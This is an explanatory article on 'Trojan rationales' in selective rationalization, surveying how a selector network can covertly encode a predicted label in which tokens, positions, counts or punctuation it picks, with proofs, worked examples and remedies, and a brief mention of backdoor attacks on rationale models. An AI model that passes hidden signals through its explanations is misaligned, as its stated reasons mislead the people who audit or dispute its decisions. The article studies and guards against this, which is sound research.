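# Trojan rationales: how a text selector can encode the predicted label in its choice of tokens

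## What a selector, a predictor and a rationale are

Selective rationalization is a way of building text classifiers that give a reason for each answer. One neural network, the selector, picks a few tokens (words or punctuation marks) from a text. A second network, the predictor, receives only those tokens and outputs a label, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The selected tokens are the rationale, which the user gets as the explanation of the label. In a Trojan rationale, the selector passes the label to the predictor through which tokens it picks instead of through what they mean.

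Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example from a model trained to tell whether a beer review was favourable about the beer's appearance. One review opens by describing a murky, semi-opaque honey colour and a low head, then moves on to smell and taste. The model correctly labelled it positive, but its entire rationale was a full stop. They say the selector included a full stop in the rationale for a positive review and left it out for a negative one, so the predictor could rely on its presence alone. They call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

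The word "Trojan" comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which uses it for an explanation that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. This differs from a planted backdoor, where an attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger phrase flips the prediction. *Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues) shows that rationale models can also be vulnerable to such backdoors.

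### The two-part model

The design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Write the text as x = (x₁, …, x_l), with one vector for each of its l words. The selector outputs a mask z = (z₁, …, z_l), which has a one for each word it keeps and a zero for each word it drops. Multiplying the two position by position gives the rationale, z ⊙ x, and the predictor computes the label from that:

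z = sel(x), ŷ = pred(z ⊙ x)

For the six tokens "lovely colour , thin taste ." and the mask 1 1 0 0 0 0, the predictor receives "lovely colour" followed by four blanks.

The blanks are typically vectors of zeros that stay in their places, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) still builds the model this way. The predictor therefore receives the mask as well as the words, since it can tell which positions are empty. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data because a predictor that trains alongside its selector can learn to use the pattern of zeros.

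Papers use different names for the two parts, and "encoder" can mean either one. Lei and colleagues called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". In *ERASER*, a widely used benchmark for rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) called the selector the "encoder" and the predictor the "decoder". "Selector" and "predictor" are Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. They also prefer "highlight" to "rationale", arguing that people rationalize with intent and that the selection may involve none.

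### Training without marked rationales

Nobody shows the selector which words are the right ones. The training data consist of texts and their labels, which in the main experiment of Lei and colleagues were beer reviews and the star ratings that reviewers gave for appearance, smell and palate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The selector assigns each word a probability of selection and draws a mask from those probabilities. The predictor then estimates the rating from whatever words survive. The mask has a cost:

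cost = ‖pred(z ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the squared difference between the prediction and the true rating y. The other two are penalties on the mask, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ that the experimenter sets.

Training minimises the expected loss over all the masks the selector might draw. Computing this exactly is infeasible, because a review of average length has about 145 words and therefore 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few masks per text and averaged the resulting gradients. Each update adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce its error on the sampled rationales, and the selector's weights to make masks with low loss more likely. Many later models, including Dai and Goebel's, replace this sampled estimate with a smooth approximation to the sampling step, so that gradients can pass directly from the predictor to the selector.

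Either way, the two networks train together and adapt to each other. Dai and Goebel describe this as a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor needs well-chosen words to learn from. The only sign that a word was a good choice is that this particular predictor did well with it.

The penalties are meant to make the rationale readable. The λ₁ term counts selected words, and the λ₂ term discourages fragments by counting switches between selected and unselected words. The masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 both select three words, but the first has two switches and the second has five. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for their tests of rationale quality, and λ₂ at twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0021 for the three-word phrase and 0.0039 for the three scattered words. Penalties of this size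 are large enough to shape what the selector does, because a twenty-word rationale adds 0.006 for its length alone, while Lei and colleagues' best predictor working from full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

Later work changed the length term because penalising a plain count makes it hard to control rationale length. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) penalises only the excess over a set length. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target, usually 10% of the tokens for their movie reviews, so rationales that are too short are penalised as well as those that are too long.

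None of these penalties depends on what the selected words are. Lei and colleagues said they assumed that a short selection is interpretable and concentrated on making it sufficient. Under their formula, a lone full stop in the middle of a review receives a penalty of 0.0015, which is lower than the penalty for any phrase in the same spot.

The model still did well when they tested it on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect that each sentence covers. When it selected 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words were in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which gives each word a soft weight, reached 80.6%, and a linear classifier over single words and word pairs reached 38.3%, with each selecting 13% of the words. The selector's figure for palate was lower, at 80.2%. These results are impressive for a selector that had never received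 a marked rationale. But the percentages only measure whether the selected words come from the right sentences, and a model could score well even if its predictor relied on something other than the words' meaning.

### Why the design counted as faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the information the model used. Many popular kinds of explanation are unfaithful or can't be shown to be faithful. Attention weights are the standard example. In a modern network, the vector at one position can hold information from every other position, so a high weight on the word "murky" may reflect something elsewhere in the review.

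Hard selection seemed to guarantee faithful rationales. Jain and colleagues called their version "faithful by construction", because the extracted snippet "was the only text available to the predictor". Their version trains the selector and predictor separately, but the argument also applies to the jointly trained model of 2016. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction "certification of exclusion". DeYoung and colleagues regarded models of this type as "inherently faithful", so they reported only how well these models' rationales agreed with human ones and computed faithfulness scores only for other kinds of model.

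The guarantee that an unselected word "contributes nothing" applies only to the predictor, which never receives that word. The selector reads the whole text and outputs the mask, so an unselected word can still change the label by changing which words the selector picks. In the beer review, the predictor never received the description, but any part of it may have influenced whether the full stop was in the rationale.

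How much this matters depends on what people want a highlight for. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses. Someone may want to dispute a decision, perhaps in a legal setting, by objecting that the model ignored the unselected words or by arguing that the selected words do not support the outcome. A developer debugging the model needs to know whether an error came from looking at the wrong part of the text or from a bad prediction on the right part. A user who does not know the correct answer may want advice about which passage matters and whether the model seems trustworthy.

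A rationale that consists only of a full stop helps none of them. The person disputing the decision cannot safely say that the model ignored the beer's colour, since the selector may have relied on it. The developer would conclude that the model had used the wrong part of the text, when the selector may have used the right part and then passed on only the predicted label. The user seeking advice would probably lose confidence in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this can happen even when the model's decision was reasonable and informed.

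### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers judge rationales largely by two properties, sufficiency and brevity. A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole text does. Lei and colleagues built their training objective around sufficiency, and it remains a standard requirement. For example, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), a study of decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, requires rationales to be sufficient and as short as possible.

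A rationale is comprehensive if the text left outside it does not predict the label well. Yu and colleagues added this condition in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) because the original training objective did not constrain the leftover text. Suppose a review contains five separate complaints and the rationale consists of one of them. The rationale may well be sufficient, but it is not comprehensive, because the other four complaints would still predict the label.

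DeYoung and colleagues turned both ideas into scores. Let m(x)_j be the probability that a model m gives to its predicted class j when it receives the full text x. Let r be the rationale, and let x \ r be the text with the rationale removed. Then:

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

Say a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review without the rationale. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are good results, because a good rationale has a *low* sufficiency score and a *high* comprehensiveness score. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident in its original prediction when the rationale was removed.

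Real scores are usually less clear-cut. For one movie-review classifier, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens with LIME, a method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Averaged over rationales ranging from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, sufficiency was 0.093 and comprehensiveness was 0.187. Randomly ranked tokens scored clearly worse on both, at 0.330 and 0.058.

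Yu and colleagues hoped that comprehensiveness would expose rationales like the full stop, since a selector that sends only punctuation leaves all the informative words behind. Whether it does depends on which model evaluates the unselected words. Yu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on them, and that predictor could learn to predict the label from a description of the beer. The ERASER formula instead reuses m, the model that made the original prediction. If m has learned to predict from full stops, it may be unable to get the label from the description even when all of it remains.

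## How position, count, punctuation and word choice can carry a label

Including or leaving out a full stop is one way for a selector to pass on a label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three kinds of code. In a "highlight signal", the mask carries the label and the words are irrelevant. In an "arbitrary token mapping", particular tokens stand for particular classes, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. With a "default class", the predictor outputs one class whenever it receives no evidence for the others. Other codes are possible, because Jacovi and Goldberg define a Trojan explanation by what a user expects, which they think allows "limitless possible exploits".

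A short invented review can show how each code works:

> poured amber , thin head . would not buy again

The review has ten tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and its label is negative. ("Head" is the foam on a beer.) A useful rationale would be "would not buy". In the codes below, the selector instead classifies the whole review as negative and then picks tokens by a rule that the predictor has learned to decode.

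### Position and number of tokens

The simplest position code comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. If the last word stands for negative, the selector gives a ten-word negative text ending in "again" the mask 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1, and the predictor receives nine blanks followed by "again". The predictor only has to check whether the last slot holds a word, so it would output "negative" even if that word were "delicious".

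The penalties in the 2016 model do little to discourage this. With the same weights as before, selecting a single token at the edge of the text adds a penalty of 0.0009, compared with 0.0015 for one in the middle, because it creates one switch instead of two.

A rationale that consists of "again" would look odd to a reader, but some position codes produce rationales that look normal. Suppose the selector always picks four consecutive tokens, starting at an even-numbered position for negative reviews and an odd-numbered position for positive ones. For the invented review, it could send tokens 2 to 5, "amber , thin head", to signal a negative label, or tokens 3 to 6, ", thin head .", to signal a positive one. Both selections receive the same penalty because they have the same length and the same number of switches. Both also contain the remark about the foam, so a reader would have no reason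 to check where the phrase began.

The number of selected tokens can also carry the label. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a selector that signals a particular class by highlighting more tokens than it leaves out. For the invented review, it might send two tokens for negative and seven for positive, and the predictor would count the tokens and ignore their content.

Penalties on length discourage such a large difference, but a small one can carry the label just as well. Liu and colleagues, for instance, penalise the distance from a target share of tokens. If the target is 10% and a review has 100 tokens, a selector could select nine tokens for negative and eleven for positive, missing the target by only one percentage point each time. To remove the code completely, the model would have to select the same number of tokens from every text, or a number that depends only on the text's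 length.

### Punctuation and arbitrary words

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a punctuation code for a task with two classes. The selector sends a full stop when its prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. For the invented review, the predictor receives only the comma in slot 3. The comma itself stands for "negative", so the predictor doesn't need its position.

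This may seem strange, since commas are common in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Liu and colleagues explain it by separating how a token relates to the label in the original texts from how it relates to the label after selection. Let Y = 1 mean that a review is positive, let T be a pattern such as a comma, let Z be the rationale and let g be the selector. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a comma can be uninformative in the texts and informative in the rationales:

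P(Y = 1 | T) = 0.5, but P(Y = 1 | Z = T, g) < 0.5

For example, suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, all containing at least one comma and one full stop. If the selector classifies 90% of each group correctly and then applies the punctuation code, it sends a comma for 450 negative reviews and 50 positive ones. A review whose rationale is a comma is therefore negative with a probability of 0.9, even though every review contains a comma. The predictor can match the selector's 90% accuracy by learning two symbols, which is how the selector may end up "doing all of the work", as Hsia and colleagues put it.

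Ordinary words can carry the label just as well. The selector could select "poured" for negative reviews and "beer" for positive ones, if most reviews contain both. If they don't, it could use a list of words for each label, so that a review is more likely to contain a suitable one. Jacovi and Goldberg also mention codes based on the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes.

Some word codes are harder to spot because the selected words have something to do with the task. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, call a code a "handshake" if it uses the selected tokens to pass on information from the unselected ones. They give a hypothetical example for a model of the 2016 type that scores sentiment from 0 to 1. The first rule that matches the text applies:

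| The text contains | The selector picks | The predictor outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0.5 |

The word "very" can appear in praise or criticism, as in "very good" or "very bad". It gets a score of 1 here because the selector selects it only when "good" comes next. "Good" matters in the first three rows, but the rationale includes it in only one. A selection like "very" is what *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls an encoding explanation, because it predicts the label better than its own content should allow.

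Camburu and colleagues look for handshakes by feeding the rationale back into the model as if it were a complete text. They keep a text only if the selector picks the same tokens on the second pass, and they argue that this rules out a handshake. The test exposes the example in the table, because the selector picks nothing when given only "very" and the score falls from 1 to 0.5. But it could miss a punctuation code. A selector might pick a full stop for every positive review and pick it again when given only the full stop. The second pass would then return the same rationale and the same prediction, even though the selector had originally used the words of the review to decide which punctuation mark to pick.

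### The default class

With two classes, a model needs evidence for only one. Suppose the selector sends words of praise from positive reviews and nothing from negative ones. For the invented review, the predictor receives ten blanks and outputs "negative". The rationales for positive reviews would be good explanations, but those for negative reviews would be empty. A selector that has to pick something could send filler such as "poured amber", which would work as long as the predictor did not treat it as praise.

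When a predictor receives only blanks, its output can depend solely on a bias term, a constant that the final layer adds before computing a probability. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, set this constant by hand in a model that detects personal attacks in online comments. With the usual random starting value, an empty rationale gives a probability of roughly 0.5 that the comment contains an attack. They set the constant to −2.94, which lowers the probability to 0.05, and the model's performance improved. Camburu and colleagues found that the 2016 model can also select nothing and output its default score, for example when they gave it sentences unrelated to the task.

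A default class isn't always a Trojan. If a comment contains no attack, a moderator would expect the model to highlight nothing, so an empty rationale is reasonable. But it explains little about a negative label on a review that includes the words "would not buy". The full stop in Liu and colleagues' beer review combines a default class with a token mapping.

### How much information a mask can carry

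All of these codes need very little room. Suppose a selector picks exactly 10 tokens from a review of 100. The number of possible masks is

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 44, so the choice of mask can carry up to 44 bits. One bit is enough for a label with two classes, and a label with 20 classes needs about 4.3 bits.

Requiring the ten tokens to form one unbroken span greatly reduces the number of possible masks. The span can start anywhere from position 1 to position 91, which leaves 91 masks, or 6.5 bits, still more than six times the one bit needed for a two-class label. Shortening the rationale doesn't solve the problem either. A selector that picks a single token from 100 has 100 possible masks, or 6.6 bits, slightly more than with a ten-token span.

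The choice of mask can encode more than the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the predictor can use each mask as an index to look up a probability for every class. With 91 possible spans, a selector could signal 91 different probabilities of a positive label, about 1.1 percentage points apart from 0 to 100%, and the predictor could output them without using the words. The paper also demonstrates this kind of encoding on images, with a digit classifier whose selector passes on a single pixel.

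These figures are upper limits, and they apply to word codes as well as position codes because the mask determines everything the predictor receives from a given review. To reach the limit, the selector would have to produce the intended mask reliably, and the predictor would have to distinguish every mask from the others. Masks are usually sampled randomly during training, so a code that depends on one exact starting position would often fail until the selection probabilities came close to zero or one. A coarser code, such as selecting from the first or second half of the text, can tolerate more error.

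### Blanking and deleting unselected tokens

The codes that can work depend on what happens to the unselected tokens. Blanks left in place show which positions were selected, most clearly in a version that Jethani and colleagues describe, where each blank is a special mask token that never occurs as a real input. If the model instead deletes the unselected tokens and joins the rest, "again" appears alone, and its position no longer shows that it was the last word of the review.

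| Code | With blanks left in place | With unselected tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First word or last word | works | fails, unless the word reveals its position |
| Odd or even starting position | works | fails |
| Number of tokens | works | works |
| Comma or full stop | works | works |
| Two lists of words | works | works |
| Nothing selected | works | works |

Papers describe the original design in both ways. Lei and colleagues described turning the text into a "shorter" sequence of words, which suggests deletion. Liu and colleagues describe the same design as multiplication by zeros and ones, which leaves the gaps in place. The difference is easy to overlook because the highlighted words look the same either way.

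Carton and colleagues' predictor treats unselected tokens almost as if they had been deleted. It is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. When it reaches an unselected token, it carries forward the previous state, so gaps between selected tokens have little or no effect.

They still saw a risk from blanks in their model's second predictor, which reads the text outside the rationale. If the selector removes every insult, the gaps indicate that the comment contained an attack. To prevent this, they sorted each training batch by label and gave half of the comments the mask of a comment from the opposite end of the batch. A harmless comment could then have an abusive comment's gaps, so the second predictor could no longer rely on them.

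Deleting the unselected words doesn't always hide the position of the selected ones, because some words tend to occur in particular places. The beer review in Liu and colleagues' example uses single letters as headings, with "a" for appearance near the start and "o" for the overall verdict near the end. If many reviews follow this pattern, a selector could select "a" for one class and "o" for the other. The predictor would receive one letter with no blanks around it, but the letter would still indicate which end of the review it came from.

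Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, remove even more of the structure by having the selector send the predictor a bag of words, a collection of words with no order, to explain an existing classifier's output. The selector and predictor train together, so Treviso and Martins took several steps to prevent what they call "trivial" protocols. They banned stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "would". They also hid the classifier's prediction from the selector for much of the training, and by the end the selector received it only 20% of the time. Finally, they used a simple linear predictor because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

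These measures make several codes harder to learn. A selector can't encode the label in token positions, or by choosing "the" for one class and "a" for the other. But a code based on word lists only requires a separate weight for each word, which a linear predictor has. The predictor could learn a negative weight for "amber" and a positive weight for "golden", neither of which is a stopword.

### Colour words in a trained model

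The codes described so far are mostly constructed examples, although Jacovi and Goldberg found that masks and punctuation counts from trained models predict the models' decisions to some extent. Yu and colleagues give a more specific case in Appendix B, where a model of the 2016 type classified beer reviews by what they said about appearance. Its rationales consisted of colour words, which the model seemed to have split between the two classes. Its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the full text.

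This looks a lot like a code made of two word lists. In the invented review, "amber" describes the beer's colour but not whether the reviewer liked it, whereas "thin head" is closer to a judgement. If a model can classify about three quarters of reviews correctly from words like "amber", the selector may be choosing the colour to match a label it has already computed. This is more likely if a review mentions several colours, because the selector can then choose among them.

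But colour can also be real evidence about appearance, so a colour word in an appearance rationale is much less suspicious than a full stop. Reviewers may prefer the look of some beers to others, in which case certain colours would predict the rating without any help from the selector. Lei and colleagues introduced their method with a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale they wanted was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". That phrase is better evidence than a colour alone because it includes the words "very pleasant".

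The accuracy gap of 5.9 percentage points doesn't show whether the selector used a code. A selector that used one would fall short of 82.3% if some reviews lacked a colour from the right list. A selector that picked colours without encoding the label would also fall short, because colour is only part of what reviewers say about appearance.

Training a classifier on *all* the colour words in each review, including those the selector left out, would be more informative. If this classifier also reached about 76%, the colours themselves would probably explain the result. A much lower figure would suggest that the selector's choice was adding information about the label. Even then, the choice might be legitimate, for example if the selector picked the colour of the beer and ignored the colour of the foam.

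## Why joint training allows the label to be encoded

A code only works if the selector produces it and the predictor decodes it. Nobody programs either network to do so, so the code has to emerge from training. Jethani and colleagues write down the objective that jointly trained models share. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{z ∼ sel(x)} [ log pred(y | m(x, z)) − λR(z) ]

The first E averages over texts x with their labels y, and the second over the masks z that the selector draws for each text. The masked input, m(x, z), is the text with blanks in place of the unselected tokens. The log term is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label, which is 0 when that probability is 1 and negative otherwise. R(z) is the size of the selection, for example the number of tokens, and λ sets the penalty for each token. The 2016 model has a similar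 objective, with squared error in place of the log term and an extra penalty on fragmented selections.

Suppose that, for the invented review, one predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when it sees "would not buy", and another, which has learned the punctuation code, gives the same probability when it sees a comma. The log term is −0.105 in both cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the three words score −0.135 and the comma scores higher, at −0.115. The score depends only on the probability and the token count, so it is the same whether the predictor used the meaning of a word or an arbitrary convention to reach that probability.

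Ellinson and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. The *values* of the selected features are supposed to predict the label, but the loss measures how well the whole masked input predicts it, including which features are blank. They prove that this loss and one based only on the selected values can have different optima. In one of their examples, an ice-cream seller makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. A faithful explanation would include the temperature every day. If the selector instead leaves it blank on warm days and the predictor treats a blank as "warm", the predictions are just as good and the penalty for selecting features is smaller. Their proof covers numerical targets as well as classes.

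### Why one token can be enough

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives the most extreme result. Suppose an input has D features, which for a text are its tokens, and the label is one of K classes. If the input fully determines the label, K is no larger than D, and every extra token adds to the penalty, then a joint model at its optimum selects at most one token. The proof runs as follows, with the last step spelled out a little further than in the original:

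1. The selector reads the whole text, and the text determines the label. A sufficiently flexible selector can therefore work out the label by itself.
2. Assign each class its own position in the text. There are enough positions because K ≤ D. When the label is class k, the selector picks only the token at position k.
3. The predictor gives class k a probability of 1 whenever slot k is the one that holds a token. It is always right, so the log term is 0, its highest possible value.
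4. Now take any rival pair of networks that sometimes selects two or more tokens. Leave its behaviour unchanged wherever it selects nothing, and use the code everywhere else. The log term can't get worse, because the code predicts perfectly. The penalty falls wherever the rival selected several tokens, so the rival was not optimal.

The proof never uses the meaning of the selected token. For reviews with two classes, the condition K ≤ D only requires a review to have at least two tokens. Picking the first or last word according to the label is one encoding that reaches the optimum.

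Jethani and colleagues' single-pixel digit classifier comes close to this. The images have 784 pixels and there are ten classes. The model uses L2X, a joint method that selects a fixed number of features. It classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received whole images.

Jethani and colleagues tuned the selection size by trying limits from 1 to 200 pixels and keeping the smallest selection whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full classifier's. This is a reasonable way to look for concise explanations, but it favours selections that encode the label, for the same reason that a length penalty does.

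### Uncertain labels and stronger penalties

Real texts rarely determine their labels completely, since two people could write the same review and give different ratings. The best prediction is then a set of class probabilities, which a mask can also signal. Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 3 counts how many tokens this takes. The number of masks that select at most j of D tokens is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j)

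where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens from D. If the texts call for N different sets of probabilities, a code can reproduce all of them with at most J tokens, where J is the smallest j that makes this sum at least N. A review of 100 tokens has 101 masks with at most one token and 5,051 with at most two. With two classes, even the 101 masks can signal every whole percentage, and the rounding costs little: if the true probability is 50.5% and the code rounds it to 50%, the expected log term falls by only 0.00005.

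Lemma 3 shows that such a code exists, but unlike Lemma 1 it doesn't show that the code is the optimum. That depends on how many tokens an honest rationale needs. Suppose the honest rationale has n tokens and the code has c, and the code's average log term is lower by g because it is less accurate. With a cost of λ per token, the code wins if

λ(n − c) > g

With n = 5, c = 1 and g = 0.02, the code wins once λ exceeds 0.005. A researcher who raises λ to get crisper rationales may therefore tip the balance towards a code. (If λ is very large, the best choice is to select nothing at all.)

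Penalties that aim for a target length remove this advantage, because a ten-token code incurs the same penalty as a genuine ten-token rationale. The code can still do better on the log term, because ten words may not contain all the evidence in a long review, whereas the selector's choice of ten words can encode a prediction based on the whole review.

### What training finds

These results describe the best possible pair of networks. Ellinson and colleagues point out that training may never find their leaking solution, for instance because it settles in a local minimum. A code is also hard to start, since a signal from the selector doesn't improve predictions until the predictor can decode it.

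Liu and colleagues explain how a code could start by accident. Suppose a selector with random initial weights happens to pick a full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a review with a selected full stop has a 0.55 probability of being positive. The predictor can learn this weak cue, and the next updates push the selector to pick full stops more often in positive reviews. If the selector can tell the two kinds of review apart, the gap can keep growing.

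They also tested how easily a predictor learns from irrelevant tokens. They trained a selector only to meet the length and continuity penalties, so that it picked a random 10% of each beer review, and then trained a predictor on these selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same selections, so they contained little information about sentiment. The first predictor was less accurate on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training data. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit its training data with almost any tokens, and a selector that trains alongside it would then receive misleading feedback. It doesn't show that a selector encodes the label, because this selector had no information about the labels.

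With synthetic data, researchers can better judge how close trained models come to the optimum. Jethani and colleagues and Ellinson and colleagues both used data with eleven numerical features, where the sign of the eleventh, the control-flow feature, decides which of the others determine the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that an optimal joint model never selects the control-flow feature if each additional selected feature raises the penalty, because the choice of the other features already reveals its sign. In their tests, however, a joint model called INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases, which they attribute to incomplete optimisation.

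Ellinson and colleagues found a similar rate of about 51%. This is close to what a simpler code would produce, in which the selector leaves the feature out for one sign and includes it for the other. INVASE seems to have found a code, though not the one that selects the fewest features. On the digit images, however, it selected much the same pixels for every digit.

Joint training is also unstable on text. Jain and colleagues ran the 2016 method with five random seeds on sentences from film reviews, using the pretrained language model BERT inside both networks. When the rationales were unbroken spans, the F1 score for predicting the label (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, so one good run is weak evidence of what the next will learn. The joint models also tended to select either everything or nothing, so they had to impose a length when testing them.

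The selector's capacity and the detail of the feedback also affect whether a code develops. A code that ignores the words can't be more accurate than the selector's own classification, so a code improves accuracy less when the selector is weak. When the predictor estimates a rating on a scale, its error measures how far off it was, which may help it recognise informative words early in training. When Yu and colleagues selected 10% of the words in beer reviews, 90.1% of the selected words matched human highlights with ratings as the target, compared with 86.1% with two classes. They attribute the difference to finer supervision. This may make rationales without a code easier to learn, but codes remain possible because Ellinson and colleagues' proof also applies to numerical targets.

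### Giving the selector the predicted label

Yu and colleagues also introduced an "introspective" selector, which first classifies the full text and then chooses tokens with the predicted label as an extra input. They wanted to improve accuracy, which they thought suffered because the standard selector has no direct access to the label it has to justify. Their change removes most of the capacity problem, because the selector no longer has to work out the label while choosing tokens.

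They tested it on reviews that discuss only a beer's appearance, with about eight selected words per review, and on sentences where the task is to name the relation between two marked entities, such as cause and effect. For the standard and label-aware selectors, they trained a separate classifier on the unselected text to see how much evidence remained there. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

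| Selector | Beer, from the rationale | Beer, from the leftover text | Relations, from the rationale | Relations, from the leftover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Standard joint model | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |

On the beer reviews, the label-aware model almost matched the 87.1% accuracy of a classifier that used the full text. But its leftover text still predicted the label with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the text left over after a random selection. Reviews often repeat themselves, which explains why some evidence remains after any short selection, but not why more remained than after a random one. If the selector had picked the most informative words, the leftover accuracy should have fallen below 83.1%, as it did for the standard model.

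One explanation is that the selected words were less informative than random ones, in which case most of the 87.0% must have come from the choice of words. Another is that the classifier for the leftover text learned to use the gaps. In that case the mask revealed the label, but it could do so even if the selected words were good evidence. The difference between 85.8% and 83.1% is small, but it is consistent with a second experiment, on reviews that cover several aspects of a beer. When selecting 10% of the words, the label-aware selector raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, while precision against human highlights fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

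Adding an adversary reduced the effect. The adversary is a predictor that classifies the leftover text, and the selector is trained to make it fail. Leftover accuracy fell to 73.6% in the first experiment, and precision rose to 85.7% in the second.

The effect was weaker on the relation task, where accuracy on the leftover text was 56.6%, below the random selector's 64.9%. Yu and colleagues expected degeneration to be less visible on this task because it has many more classes, which makes the feedback richer.

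### Training the parts in sequence

If codes develop because two networks adapt to each other, one remedy is to train them separately, as Jain and colleagues do in FRESH. First, a support model learns to classify the full texts. An extractor, which plays the role of the selector, then scores every token using the support model's attention weights or gradients, and keeps either the highest-scoring tokens or the best unbroken span. Finally, a new predictor trains only on the extracted text. The extractor gets no feedback from this predictor, so training does not push it towards a code.

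The method lost little accuracy on film reviews. The best versions kept 30% of the text and had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the full text and 0.87 for the best version of the 2016 method.

Even when the extractor and the final predictor are trained separately, the selection can still encode the label, because the predictor trains on this particular extractor's choices. Jethani and colleagues make the same point about ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a classifier on masked inputs and so lets it learn whatever the selection encodes. In FRESH, the extractor's scores come from a model that has learned to predict the label. If that model happened to attend to "but" in negative reviews and "and" in positive ones, the final predictor could learn the pattern even though most reviews contain both words. FRESH limits other ways of encoding the label. It fixes the share of tokens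 to keep, so their number can't encode the label, and its predictor trains only on the extracted snippets, which hides most information about position.

A test with human readers suggests that any accidental code had only a small effect on the film reviews. People who saw only FRESH's unbroken spans identified the sentiment of 92% of the reviews, compared with 84% for random spans of the same length. The readers had no chance to learn a code, yet they did almost as well as the trained predictor. The result was much less reassuring on a question-answering task, where readers were right 69% of the time with FRESH's spans and 65% with random spans. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't readily show why the extractor chose a particular rationale.

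### Pretrained transformers as selectors

Much of the early work used small recurrent networks. Pretrained transformers are usually better classifiers, but they can choose worse rationales. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that replacing a one-layer recurrent network with BERT in the standard joint model lowered the F1 score for agreement with human highlights on beer aroma from 41.8 to 32.0 out of 100.

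They also counted "rationalization failures", where the prediction is correct but the rationale is mostly irrelevant. By one definition, the rationale covers at most 20% of the human highlight, and at least 30% of the rationale's tokens are punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions. BERT failed on 47.7% of the test reviews by this definition. But 30% is a low threshold, because ordinary English contains many such tokens. With a threshold of 50%, BERT failed on 12.4%.

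Yuan and colleagues think the selector fails because BERT's final layers make the vectors for different tokens too similar, which makes useful tokens hard to distinguish from useless ones. Choosing tokens at an earlier layer, along with gradual pruning and extra training on the full text, raised the F1 score on aroma from 32.0 to 64.0. A stronger selector is also better able to encode the label, which could contribute to the failures. Agreement with human highlights can't separate the two explanations, because a selector can miss the highlighted words without encoding the label.

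Their remedy may also let the predictor use unselected text, even if the mask does not encode the label. The first seven of BERT's twelve layers select the rationale, and the other five make the prediction. If those five receive vectors that the first seven have already processed, the vector for a selected word can contain information from the rest of the review.

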